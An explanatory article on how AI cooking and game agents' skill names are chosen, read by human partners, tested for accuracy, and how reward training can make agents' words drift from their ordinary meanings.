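# Understanding an AI partner's skills and plans in natural language

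## Skills, skill names and what it means to understand them

Human-AI coordination is the branch of artificial intelligence research on software agents and robots that share a task with a person. Many of these agents choose among *skills*, reusable pieces of behaviour that each last several low-level actions, instead of choosing every movement separately. A cooking agent might have one skill for getting an onion and another for serving soup. A *skill name* is the word or phrase in ordinary language that a designer attaches to a skill, such as "fetch onion" or "serve soup". A *plan* is an ordered set of skills or actions meant to reach a goal.

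Skill names let people talk about an agent's behaviour without listing its movements. Designers often also assume that a human partner who reads the name knows what the agent is about to do. That assumption involves language, the agent's training and how quickly people can use what they read.

### The shared kitchen

The usual test bed is Overcooked-AI, a two-player research version of the video game *Overcooked*. Carroll and colleagues introduced it in 2019. Two cooks, one of them an AI agent, share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. At each time step, each cook moves one square, stays put or interacts with whatever is in front of it. To serve a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, one at a time, wait for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry the dish to a serving counter. They score as a team.

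Details vary between studies. A game often runs for 400 steps, but *VS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI models that take in both images and text, uses 50. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) adds tomatoes, lettuce and chopping, and replaces single movements with high-level actions such as "get tomato" and "deliver".

Cooks cannot walk through counters or each other, so how they need to coordinate depends on the kitchen's layout. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the five standard layouts. Cramped Room has a single pot and so little floor that the cooks keep blocking each other. Coordination Ring is a narrow, looped corridor that the cooks need to go round in compatible directions. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks. One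 has the onions and dishes and the other has the pots and the serving counter, so they can't serve soup without passing items across. Counter Circuit is a larger loop where it helps to leave an onion on the counter for the partner to pick up. Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a short walk to some supplies and a long walk to others.

Both cooks see the whole kitchen at all times. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) value the game because this means any trouble between the cooks comes from the partner's behaviour, not from missing information.

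### From a skill to a movement

An agent with skills has a high-level part that picks a skill and a low-level part that carries it out. In Ahmad and colleagues' agent, a *manager* selects a skill based on the current state of the game, and a *controller* then chooses each move based on the state and the active skill. After every move, a *termination function* determines whether the skill continues or the manager chooses again, so a skill has no fixed length.

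The skills in this design have numbers instead of names. There are six (five in Forced Coordination), and training determines what each one does. The agent is rewarded for soups and for keeping its skills distinct. Without the second reward, the skills tend to converge on much the same behaviour, or a single skill tends to run for the entire game. A designer who wanted to show "fetch onion" on the screen would have to watch a skill, decide what it does and then write the label. The behaviour under that label would still vary, because the same skill can play out differently with a fast partner than with a slow one.

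Zhang and colleagues start with actions that have readable descriptions, such as picking up an onion. A large language model writes a decision tree of if-then rules. Part of the tree predicts what the partner will do, and the rest uses that prediction to choose the agent's own action. A separate program, the *executor*, turns the chosen action into movements and interactions, picks a destination the cook can reach, and logs a failure when the action is impossible.

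The human partner may see a skill's name, its behaviour or both. Someone who reads the decision tree before a game sees only names, while someone who plays beside an agent with numbered skills sees only behaviour, because the skills have no names. If an agent displayed "fetch onion" above its head as it walked, the person would see both and could check whether the behaviour matched the name.

### The assumption, and where it can break

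Zhang and colleagues state the assumption plainly when they write that they chose a tree structure "because it is easy for humans to inspect and revise". This is a reasonable claim about auditing, since an engineer can find the branch that sent the agent to the wrong place. The tree is less useful to a person cooking alongside the agent. A branch that ends in "pick up onion" doesn't specify which onions to pick up or which way to go around the counter. The executor settles both, and these details determine whether two cooks collide. The result Zhang and colleagues report from games with human partners is team reward, but a pair can score well without the human understanding the tree at all.

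The idea of naming skills is older than language models. In *playbook control*, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews, an operator directs automation, such as a set of uncrewed aircraft, by picking from a list of preset behaviours called "plays". Each play is a template known to work for a particular goal. The review reports that users find playbooks easy to understand, and it lists among their possible benefits a vocabulary for sharing expectations between people and automation. This is encouraging evidence for naming skills, but designers write a play's behaviour and label together, and the operator chooses the play. A learned skill's behaviour comes from training, and the agent chooses the skill, so the person has to find out which one it chose. The National Academies noted that, as of 2022, play-based designs did not yet include deep-learning systems.

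People do coin such names for themselves. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about agents that plan with a human observer in mind, give the example of "pick and roll" in basketball, a short name for a whole stretch of coordinated movement that would otherwise take a long description. But the players have practised the movement, and a newcomer who had only heard the phrase would not know where to run. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that many modern systems develop internal representations that don't translate directly into human vocabulary.

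For a skill name to help a partner, then, three links have to hold.

The person has to understand a skill's name as the designer meant it. "Fetch onion" could end with the onion in the agent's hands, in the pot, or on the counter next to the partner. Some descriptions are also more specific than others. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) lists the sentences that best match stretches of Overcooked play, with a similarity score for each. For Cramped Room the sentence begins "I quickly grab onions from the pile and place them in the pot", which a partner could use. For Asymmetric Advantages it is "I maneuver around obstacles effectively", which would not help a partner predict where the cook will be in three seconds. The sentence for Coordination Ring, about avoiding congestion, is nearly as vague, yet it scores about 0.95, while the onion sentence scores about 0.91. Scores from different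 kitchens may not be comparable, but a high score evidently does not make a sentence useful for prediction.

The agent has to behave as the skill's name describes. It may fail because the controller performs the skill badly or the partner is in the way. It may also fail because training has moved the agent's use of words away from their ordinary meaning, which researchers call *semantic drift*.

The person also has to be able to use the information in time. In demonstration sessions that Ahmad and colleagues ran with a human cook, 80 seconds of play came to about 482 steps, or six a second. At that speed, a twelve-step skill lasts two seconds, during which the person would have to notice the label, understand it and change course while steering their own cook.

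Keeping the links apart matters for reading the experiments. A questionnaire on what labels mean tests the reading and nothing else, and a log that compares announced skills with actual moves tests only the agent. Team score mixes all three with everything else that goes on in a kitchen. Small failures also add up: if each link held nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold 73% of the time. (Those numbers are invented; nobody should expect the links to be equally strong.)

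### Legible, predictable, explicable

People learn about an AI partner's skills from the skills' names and also by watching the AI act. Researchers have separate terms for what an observer can learn by watching.

Two of them get their modern definitions from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, a 2013 paper on robot arms by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa. *Legibility* is how readily an observer can tell what an agent is trying to do. In the narrow technical sense, it is how well the observer can infer the goal from the start of the behaviour. *Predictability* is how well an observer who already knows the goal can say what the agent will do next.

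If the onions and the dishes are side by side at the far end of the kitchen, an agent going for the onions can make its goal legible by moving to the onion side at once. If it walks straight up the middle instead, its partner can't tell which it is heading for until the last moment.

To illustrate predictability, suppose the partner knows that the agent is taking an onion to the pot, and that two equally short routes lead there, one on each side of a central counter. The partner can only guess the agent's next step. Once the agent steps left, only one sensible route remains, and the partner can predict every move after that.

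Dragan and colleagues showed in experiments that making a goal easy to infer can conflict with moving predictably. If an agent swings wider of the dishes than it needs to, an observer can infer its goal sooner. But someone who already knew the goal would have expected the shorter path and would be surprised by the detour.

Legibility is also a matter of degree. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, filmed a robot arm reaching for one of three coloured objects, stopped the video partway through and asked viewers to guess which object it was. They measured legibility by the share of correct guesses, which depended on how much of the movement viewers had seen and, in a further test with simulated videos, on the viewing angle. Overcooked players see the whole kitchen from above, so the angle at least is not a problem there.

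*Explicability* is the degree to which an observer can assign each of an agent's actions to a task that makes sense to them. Sreedharan and colleagues credit Yu Zhang and colleagues with introducing the term in 2017, and define a plan as more explicable the closer it is to some plan the observer expects. A cook that carries a clean dish to an empty pot and stands there is inexplicable, since no step of making soup requires a dish yet. Carrying an onion to a bare counter looks just as odd until the observer notices the other cook behind that counter with the pot, because explicability depends on how the observer understands the task.

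Explicable behaviour is not always predictable. Both routes round the central counter make sense, but the partner can't tell which one the agent will take. Behaviour can also be easy to predict but hard to make sense of, as when a cook walks a pointless lap of a one-way corridor.

A skill name helps a partner understand an agent's goal more than its route or its reasons. A partner who reads "fetch onion" already knows the goal, so the agent has less need to move in a way that reveals it. The name doesn't narrow down the route. If the pot is already full, the name may make the agent's behaviour more baffling, because the partner now knows for certain that it is going for an onion but can't see why.

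### Why partners need to predict each other

When a soup is ready, one cook should deliver it and the other should start on the next pot. Zhang and colleagues use this case to explain why their agent predicts what its partner will do. If the agent expects the human to take the soup, it can fetch onions instead of also going to deliver it. The human needs to predict the agent too, so that they can divide the work, stay out of a corridor the agent is about to enter, and have an onion on the counter when the agent comes for it.

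Even a partner who knows Overcooked well cannot work out from that knowledge alone which plan the agent will follow. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* observes that many different joint plans in the game bring similar rewards, so success depends on conventions as well as on what each cook can do. For example, moving around the kitchen clockwise may work as well as moving anticlockwise.

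In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) list four requirements for joint activity among people. The participants must agree, often tacitly, to work together, be predictable to one another, be able to redirect one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and beliefs they share. Klein and colleagues argue that when tasks depend heavily on each other, people can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what others will do. Skilled teams learn to make these predictions through long experience together, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on written procedures instead. A person who meets an AI agent for the first time is closer to the situation of a high-turnover organisation.

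Their article draws on research on human teams and aviation and reports no experiment. It is more than twenty years old, but some of it still applies. They recall that highly automated flight decks left airline pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next, and they ask designers to make an agent's intentions and upcoming actions obvious. Naming a skill is one way to attempt this with little effort. They add that signalling takes time and effort on both sides, and that people often guess at a teammate's thinking by consulting their own, which usually fails with machines. So a reader who sees the skill name "fetch onion" will probably assume the agent fetches it the way they would.

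Klein and colleagues also thought it ironic that the more an agent adjusts to its operator, the harder it may be for the operator to predict. A recent agent by Ahmad and colleagues adapts by switching skills according to what its partner does, for example whether a human goes round Coordination Ring clockwise or counterclockwise. They call the resulting action patterns predictable because recorded stretches of play group neatly by skill when a computer compares them. This grouping doesn't show whether a human partner notices the patterns, and from human play they measured only trajectories and rewards.

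### Hanabi

Some of the relevant experiments use Hanabi, a card game that Bard and colleagues proposed as a challenge for AI research in 2020. Each card has one of five colours and a number from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. Together they try to build one pile per colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint can only point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a single partner's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, and each hint uses one while each discard recovers one. The game ends if the team plays three cards wrongly.

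Because hints are so limited, players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. "This card is red" often means "play this card", if both players take it that way. A partner who knows only what the words mean will miss the point of the hint. Players take turns, though, so they don't have to understand a hint within two seconds.

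## Choosing skill names that people read correctly

The same skill could be named "fetch onion", "get ingredient" or "help with the soup", and someone has to choose. In most systems, designers write the names before the agent has done anything. They can also take words from the instructions people give, or name skills that the agent first learned without names. Some write out the whole skill, or the rules for using it, in several lines of text. Each of these methods can produce names that make sense to the designer but mislead the agent's partner.

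### Names from a designer's menu

*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that joins a team already tidying a house. A large language model plans for the robot by choosing from two lists that the researchers wrote. The upper list holds sub-tasks: "Explore" plus a room, "Re-place" plus an object and its destination, and "Stop". The lower list holds seven sub-skills, such as "PickupObject" plus an object, or "GoToPoint" plus a distance in each direction. A separate module turns the chosen sub-skill into movements.

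Every name on a fixed list corresponds to a routine the robot has, and the blank after the name lets one skill work for every object in the house. "PickupObject laptop" is hard to misread, but most people would take "Re-place laptop" to mean swapping the laptop for another one, when it means putting a misplaced laptop where it belongs. "Explore" is also awkward because it appears on both lists, once with a room to search and once with nothing after it.

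These names did no harm in the experiments because all the teammates were other robots (a footnote excludes humans) and the language model's prompt explained each name in detail. A person who sees only the name on a screen lacks that explanation, and a designer who knows what the code does will find it hard to notice that it is missing.

### Names from people's instructions

Designers could avoid some misreadings by taking skill names from the people who will work with the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 cooking agent, built by Jijia Liu and others, that players command through a chat window. The agent matches each message to a macro-action, a ready-made behaviour much like a skill. Such an agent could use the player's words as the skill's name. This would suit that player, but others might have described the skill differently.

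For *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) collected the words that people spontaneously used for objects in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A 1983 paper by the same four researchers, which Durusau quotes on his blog *Another Word For It*, puts the probability at 10 to 20 percent for random pairs of people. Main-course recipes were among the things people had to name.

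Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of people who would pick each word for a skill. The chance that two random people pick the same word is p₁² + p₂² + …, so the square of the most popular word's share can't exceed that total. If the total is below 0.20, the most popular word's share must be below √0.20, or about 45%. Even the most popular name would therefore be the first choice of fewer than half the people, at least for a typical object in these studies.

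Asking people which word they would use is still worthwhile. If two people choose the same word 15% of the time, a designer's own favourite will match another person's first choice about 15% of the time. The most popular word will match between 15% and 39% of people, depending on how the remaining choices are spread, but a designer can find it only by asking a fair number of people.

Furnas and colleagues studied users who had to produce a word that a computer would recognise. A program that accepted only its designer's favourite word would fail on more than four out of five first attempts. A person who reads "fetch onion" in the kitchen only has to understand it, and will manage even if they would have said "grab an onion". The figures therefore show that an author's sense that a word is obvious is poor evidence that others will find it obvious, but they don't measure how often people misread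 skill names. When the person also gives orders, they have the same problem as Furnas's users, so the agent needs to accept many words for each skill even if it displays just one.

### Skills that begin as numbers

Some agents have skills before anyone names them. The cooking agent with numbered skills comes from a training method that Ahmad and colleagues call Partner-Aware Skill Discovery. Its six numbers have no meaning at the start of training. The agent plays 30 games in parallel, each with a partner drawn from a pool of 16 trained agents that vary in style and ability. A program records which number is active at each moment.

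The program then compares situations from these games. A neural network represents each situation *s* as a list of numbers, and the program calculates the similarity of any two lists. The reward for *s* is the average, over other situations *s⁺* recorded under the same skill, of

exp(sim(*s*, *s⁺*)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(sim(*s*, *s′*)/τ)

where the sum covers situations from every skill, and the constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The reward is high when situations under skill 3 resemble one another, even with different partners, and look unlike situations under the other five skills. At first, the manager earns only this reward. Over ten million steps its weight falls to 0.05, and by then nearly everything the manager earns comes from the cooking.

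The same three researchers also tried rewarding differences in the agent's moves. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) use as the reward the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the active skill's move probabilities and the average move probabilities across all the skills. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Suppose the manager is equally likely to choose either of two skills. If one always steps left and the other always steps right, the agent goes left half the time on average, and each skill gets a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. If both always step left, each gets zero.

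Neither of these rewards depends on what a person would call the behaviour. Swapping skill numbers 2 and 5 throughout would leave every reward unchanged, so a second training run could easily give the same behaviour a different number. Training may also divide behaviour into skills differently from how a person would. Two skills that fetch the same onion by opposite routes earn a reward for being different, yet an onlooker would call both "fetch onion". In Coordination Ring, the most accurate name for a skill might be "go round clockwise with you", which doesn't mention cooking.

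The second paper claims to provide an "interpretable mapping" from skills to the agent's responses to its partner. But neither paper reports asking participants to identify a skill, describe one or tell two apart. The participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played with each of two agents for about 20 minutes. One paper reports 19 valid participants and the other 24, but the mean scores match to the nearest point for both agents in all five kitchens, so it would be unwise to treat these as two independent studies.

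The researchers therefore base their case for interpretability on their own reading of pictures. They show grids of how similar stretches of play are to each other, scatter plots with a colour for each skill, and drawings of the paths both cooks took in Cramped Room. The pictures are good evidence that the skills differ, which is what training rewards, but nobody checked whether a person could name a skill.

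A designer can have another model write the descriptions. The agent in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* learns from recorded demonstrations that have no descriptions. GPT-4o, which accepts images and text, receives eight randomly chosen clips at a time and an instruction to write only phrases that distinguish them. The agent then trains on these phrases, and a user can later steer it by typing a description.

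Asking for differences is sensible because a name that fits every skill is useless, but it can leave out what the clips share. If all eight clips show a cook filling a pot, mentioning the pot doesn't set any clip apart, so the model's phrases may cover only the manner of the cooking. The differences also depend on which other seven clips happened to be in the batch.

In a test with a robot that lines up a box, the descriptions seemed to match the behaviour, with average ratings from about 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. But GPT-4o both wrote the descriptions and rated them, so the scores may partly reflect GPT-4o's consistency with itself. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with random numbers in the same task, the agent did worse than it had with words but still beat an ordinary imitation-trained agent. An agent can evidently improve with meaningless labels, so better performance doesn't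 prove that anyone could learn something from reading them.

### Rules and instruction packages

Zhang and colleagues' decision tree shows when the agent will use each skill, which the skill's name alone leaves out. The tree chooses among six actions: "pickup_onion", "put_onion_in_pot", "pickup_dish", "fill_dish_with_soup", "deliver_soup" and "place_obj_on_counter". In an early version of the tree for Cramped Room, an empty-handed agent went to get a dish whenever a soup was ready, even if a pot still needed onions. The language model that reviews each game identified this fault. After it and two related faults were corrected, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7.

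The six names stayed the same through all of this, so someone who knew only the names could not have told that anything had changed. A reader of the new rules could look at a half-filled pot and predict that an empty-handed agent would get an onion next.

Readable rules can still be hard to follow. In the revised tree that Zhang and colleagues print, one rule has an empty-handed agent get an onion when a soup is ready, every pot is full and the teammate was last thought to be going for a dish. A later rule, which doesn't depend on the teammate, has the agent get a dish in the same situation. The outcome depends on which rule the program checks first, and a person reading the tree as ordinary English could easily pick the wrong one. The prompt used to produce the tree includes an instruction to make sure the conditions don't conflict. The study's 20 volunteers received instructions on the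 game, the controls and the procedure, but Zhang and colleagues don't mention showing them the tree, so we can't tell from the study whether people would read it correctly.

Designers of office software use "skill" for something larger, a package of written instructions with any scripts, templates and reference material needed for a job such as designing a presentation. In *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents*, Shu, He and colleagues (2026) propose moving some requirements of a plan made from such packages out of ordinary language and into code. A requirement should move if it holds across several separate skills, refers to a definite step or output, and can be checked by a program without judging the quality of the work. "Start the slides after the analysis is finished" meets these conditions, but "use a persuasive narrative" doesn't.

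The same division would work in a kitchen. Code could enforce "fill the dish only after the soup is ready", but "stay out of your partner's way" would remain in words because no simple check covers it. A partner could rely on the agent to follow the first instruction, but would have to learn from experience how it interprets the second.

Shu and colleagues tested their system, MetaSkill, on 20 tasks that produced documents, web pages, images and video. Its closest rival gave the agent the same plan, including the order of the steps, but relied on the agent to follow it. With one of two underlying language models, MetaSkill's output won 65.8% of comparisons against this rival, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% interval of 57.5% to 74.2%. A third language model judged only the finished files. In the audited runs, every step began after the steps it depended on had finished. So a system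 can make an agent follow a written plan. The experiment doesn't show whether people who read the packages would know what to expect from them.

Packages and trees are also too long to read while steering a cook through a kitchen at six steps a second. They suit a briefing before the game, but the agent still needs short names during play.

### How much one name should cover

A designer also has to choose how much behaviour each name covers, from "cook", which covers most of the game, to "move left", which covers a sixth of a second.

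| Name on display | What the partner can decide | What the partner still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| "Cook" | To leave the pots to the agent and handle dishes and serving | Which pot the agent is filling, and when it will need the corridor |
| "Put onion in pot" | Whether to bring another onion or do something else | Which pot, if there are several, and the route |
| "Put onion in left pot" | To take an onion to the right pot and keep clear of the left one | The route |
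| "Move left" | Not to step into that square now | The purpose, and every move after this one |

Broad skill names help people divide up the work, and detailed ones help them avoid collisions. When the partner is holding an onion, a useful name usually has a middle level of detail and includes an object and a place.

How specific a skill name should be also depends on the kitchen. Cramped Room has only one pot, so "put onion in pot" is specific enough. Coordination Ring has two, so a partner who reads the same name can't tell which pot is about to get its third onion. Zhang and colleagues' tree could not include this detail because its prompt forbids the language model from using locations. A designer could work around this by adding the pot's location to the label once the executor has picked a pot.

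That extra detail makes the label more likely to become wrong. If the human blocks the way to the left pot and the agent turns to the right one, "put onion in left pot" is no longer true, even though "put onion in pot" would still be. A designer should add a detail only if the agent usually sticks to it, or if the display can update as soon as the agent changes its plan.

Liu and colleagues' robot sends its teammates both its current sub-task and its current sub-skill, so it doesn't have to choose one level of detail. A cook could do the same with "filling left pot: fetching onion". The first half would help the partner plan the next ten seconds or so, and the second half the next two, but the partner would have twice as many words to read. Other robots can easily process both, but a human partner may not have time.

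### McDermott's objection

All of this assumes that a meaningful name is better than a meaningless one. In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that meaningful names were damaging his field. He complained that programmers give procedures suggestive names and are then misled by them. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be proved, and will probably mislead other people too. McDermott suggested calling the loop something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. He also thought that the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, should have had a duller name that described how it searched.

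People are still tempted to read too much into names. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* uses "inner speech" to mean a list of numbers computed from recent images, though it explicitly makes no claim of biological plausibility. Ahmad and colleagues write that their agent aligns its choice of skill with "human intent", based on patterns in how the two cooks moved. Likewise, a designer who has named a skill "fetch onion" is inclined to conclude that an agent wandering past the onions was about to fetch one.

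McDermott was worried about people judging their own programs, but a newcomer playing with an AI cook has different needs. If the label over the cook's head is "G0034", they can't tell from it what the cook does. They would have to watch several rounds before they connected the label with onions, and by then the game might be over. A good name saves them that time, and it is honest if someone has tested the behaviour against it and would drop the name if the test failed.

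Such a test is much easier for some names than for others. An observer can see within seconds whether a cook has picked up an onion, while people could argue for years about whether a program understands. McDermott's objection therefore has little force against names for concrete actions that someone has checked, but most of it still applies to names like "assist partner" or "coordinate", which fit almost anything the agent might do. Even a name that passes is reliable only for the version of the agent that was tested, since further training can change what the agent does under that name.

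His meaningless labels are also useful during testing. If people who see "fetch onion" predict the agent's behavior no better than people with the same practice who see "skill 3", the words add nothing. If they predict it worse, the words are misleading them.

### A naming procedure

The procedure below is a proposal built from these findings. None of the studies above tried it.

A designer would start by recording each skill from when the agent selects it to when it ends, in several kitchens and with fast, slow and awkward partners. The variety is necessary because a skill that looks like "fetch onion" beside one partner may look like "wait by the counter" beside another. The clips should be labelled only with numbers, so that the designer's preferred names don't influence viewers.

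Next, people who have never seen the agent would watch several clips of a skill and write down what the cook is doing, as they would explain it to a new partner. This resembles the labelling task in Yu Zhang and colleagues' work on explicability, except that here people supply their own words. The designer would group answers that mean the same thing and take the most common wording as the candidate name, even if fewer than half the people used it. If cooking skills are like the objects in Furnas and colleagues' study, perhaps eight people in 20 will choose the same words for a skill, and often fewer. Different words for one idea ("grab", "fetch", "get") are harmless, and the designer should keep them as alternatives if the agent takes spoken or typed orders. But if the answers express different ideas, the skill may have no single purpose that a name could describe.

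A second group would then match each candidate name to a clip. This group has to be new, because the people who proposed the names already know what they were meant to describe. The clips should be new as well. With six skills and 30 people, guessing alone would produce about five correct matches per name, so a name with eight or nine barely helps people identify the skill.

The wrong answers are the most useful because they show which skills people confuse. In an invented example, 28 of the 30 people match "fetch onion" correctly, but only 14 match "use counter", and 13 of the others choose the clip in which the agent leaves an onion for its partner. Both skills involve an onion and a counter, so "use counter" fits either. The designer could rename the two skills "take onion from counter" and "leave onion for you", then test the new names on another group. The new names should restore whatever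 detail people need to tell the skills apart, whether that is an object, a place or the partner's role.

People will still confuse some pairs of skills after two or three rounds, and by then the names are probably not the cause. If both skills call for the same response from a partner, as two routes to the same onion may in an open kitchen, the designer can give them one name. If they call for different responses, the agent needs retraining.

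## Checking that a skill does what its name says

*Name accuracy* is how often an agent that announces a skill does what people ordinarily take the name to mean. If nearly everyone who sees "fetch onion" expects the cook to come back with an onion, the name is clear, but it is inaccurate when the cook comes back with a dish. Designers can measure name accuracy only by comparing what the agent announces with what it does.

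The risk that a skill's name won't match what the agent does depends on what carries out the skill. In Zhang and colleagues' cooking agent, ordinary code carries out "pickup_onion", so the name's meaning changes only if someone edits the code. If a neural network interprets the name, further training can change the interpretation. An agent built on a language model can also announce one thing and do another within a single game, without further training.

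### How training changes what words mean

Some agents have an *instructor*, which looks at the situation and writes a command in words, and an *executor*, which reads the command and chooses the low-level actions. Designers usually train the executor first on examples of people following commands, so at first it interprets words roughly as people do. They may then train both parts together on the game's score.

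That score depends only on what the cook does, not on the instructor's words. Suppose the pot needs an onion. The instructor can send "fetch onion" to an executor that fetches onions, or "fetch dish" to an executor that has learned to fetch onions in response. Both pairs earn the same reward. But a person reading the second pair's commands would expect the agent to fetch a dish and would be wrong every time, even though the agent played perfectly.

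Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, use a small signalling game to work out when this semantic drift happens. The instructor sees a triangle or a square, with equal probability, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes the red or blue button. The pair earns a reward if the executor pushes red after a triangle or blue after a square.

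Each part has one adjustable number. The instructor's number, *i*, is the probability that it sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor's number, *e*, is the probability that it pushes the button the message names. The pair succeeds if both parts follow ordinary English or if both depart from it, so its chance of success is

*ie* + (1 − *i*)(1 − *e*)

This equals 1 when both numbers are 1. It also equals 1 when both are 0 and each message means the opposite of what it says.

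Training moves each number in the direction that raises the reward. Ignoring a constant that affects only the speed, the gradient is *e* − ½ for the instructor and *i* − ½ for the executor, so each part adapts to what the other currently does.

Suppose the instructor initially sends the right message with probability 0.3 and the executor interprets messages correctly with probability 0.6. The instructor's gradient is 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 and the executor's is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the instructor moves towards ordinary English while the executor moves away from it twice as fast. The instructor reaches only 0.33 before the executor falls below 0.5. Both gradients are then negative, and both probabilities fall to 0. The pair's success rate rises from 46% to 100%, but "push red" now makes the executor push blue.

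Jacob and colleagues prove that the executor ends up reversing the words whenever the starting values of *i* and *e* add up to less than 1. Here they add up to 0.9. Adding the two gradients shows that *i* + *e* − 1 changes at a rate equal to its own value, so if it starts below zero it keeps falling. An executor that started at 0.9 would keep its meanings with any instructor that started above 0.1, so good initial training on human examples helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that the meanings will last.

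### One executor, two tasks

As a remedy, Jacob and colleagues propose adding a second task with the buttons swapped, so that a triangle now requires blue. Each task has its own instructor, but the instructors share one executor.

Both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6, as before. The first instructor's gradient is ½*e* − ¼, or +0.05. The second instructor's gradient has the opposite sign, −0.05, because in its task the right message for a triangle is "push blue". The executor's gradient is half the difference between the two instructors' numbers, which is zero.

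The executor doesn't change at first, because both instructors tend to send "push blue" for triangles, which hurts in one task and helps equally in the other. Meanwhile, each instructor moves towards the message that makes the current executor push the right button. By the time the instructors have reached 0.35 and 0.25, the executor's gradient is +0.05 and it has begun to follow the ordinary meanings more closely. This makes the instructors' choices clearer still, and the executor ends up at 1. It would end up there from any starting point above ½, whatever starting value the two instructors shared.

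The proof needs several simplifying assumptions. Each part has a single number, so the executor can't learn "push red" while forgetting "push blue", and the two messages can't come to mean the same thing. The tasks are exact mirror images and count equally. Training proceeds in infinitely small steps, with no noise. The instructors also have to start out identical. If they started at 0.1 and 0.5, the executor's initial gradient would be −0.2, and it would end up reversing the words despite the second task.

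A cook that trains in one kitchen with one recipe has only one task in this sense. The nearest equivalent of the second task would be extra recipes or layouts that call for the same commands in different situations. Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in a much more complicated game than the one with two buttons, though not in a cooking game.

### The strategy-game test

In MiniRTS, a player gathers resources, trains units such as archers and dragons, and tries to destroy the opponent's town centre. An earlier team had recorded 5,392 games in which one person wrote commands and another carried them out. Jacob and colleagues first trained an instructor and an executor to imitate these people, and the pair won 30.3% of its games against scripted opponents. They then trained the two together to win. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most frequent human commands, so its commands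 always read as normal English, but their meanings could drift from what people had meant by them.

The multitask version had three sets of rules, which differed in how strong each unit was against the others. Each set had its own instructor, and all three instructors shared one executor.

Jacob and colleagues then paired each executor with the instructor that only imitated people, instead of the one it had trained with. An executor that still interpreted the words in their ordinary sense should cope with the change. The table gives win rates under the original rules.

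| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the imitating instructor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, one set of rules | 65.7% | 48.4% | 17.3 points |
| Multitask, three sets of rules | 76.5% | 60.7% | 15.8 points |
| Joint, three times as long | 86.9% | 59.2% | 27.7 points |
| Multitask, three times as long | 90.6% | 67.2% | 23.4 points |

The drop in win rate overstates the drift, because the imitating instructor is also a weaker strategist and would have won less often even if every word had kept its meaning. Comparing the two executors under that same instructor avoids this problem, and the multitask executor leads by 12.3 points. But it already led by 10.8 points when each executor had its own instructor, so most of its lead may simply be better play. The results after longer training are somewhat stronger evidence, because the multitask executor's lead grows from 3.7 to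 8.0 points after the swap.

A more direct test checks whether an executor follows commands, regardless of whether it wins. Jacob and colleagues gave both executors random commands to train a particular unit, such as an archer, and recorded which unit each executor trained. In a table of commands against actions, the off-diagonal entries are errors, where the executor trained a different unit from the one named. These entries added up to 2.98 for joint training and 1.98 for multitask training.

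The paper names six kinds of unit. If the table has one row for each kind and each row adds up to 1, the average command produced the wrong unit about half the time after joint training and a third of the time after multitask training. Multitask training seems to have reduced the mismatch, but a person who took the commands literally would still often be wrong. The comparison doesn't include the executor before it was trained to win, so some of the mismatch may have been there already. It also covers only cases in which the executor trained some unit, so it leaves out any in which the executor responded to "build archer" by attacking.

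Some words changed meaning more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that trained spearmen when the command was for swordsmen tended to win more. Jacob and colleagues think this shifted the meaning of "swordman" towards "spearman". Something similar could happen in a kitchen where an extra onion is more often useful than an extra dish.

None of these games included a live human partner. The imitating instructor learned from people's commands, but it could not be confused or surprised, or change its own plans after misreading the executor's plans.

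### Good English with the wrong meaning

Drift also appears when agents write their own sentences. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela paired two agents that had already learned to translate. One turned French captions into English, and the other turned that English into German. The researchers then trained the pair only on the quality of the German, and scored both languages with BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human reference. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

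One pair of agents began to use "punk" for "child". The word appeared in 15 of the 35 captions where a human translator had written "child", and in the examples Lee and colleagues give, the second agent correctly translated it as *Kind*. The agents could get most of the benefit without such changes in meaning. When the researchers froze the first agent and trained only the second, the German translations still scored 22.37.

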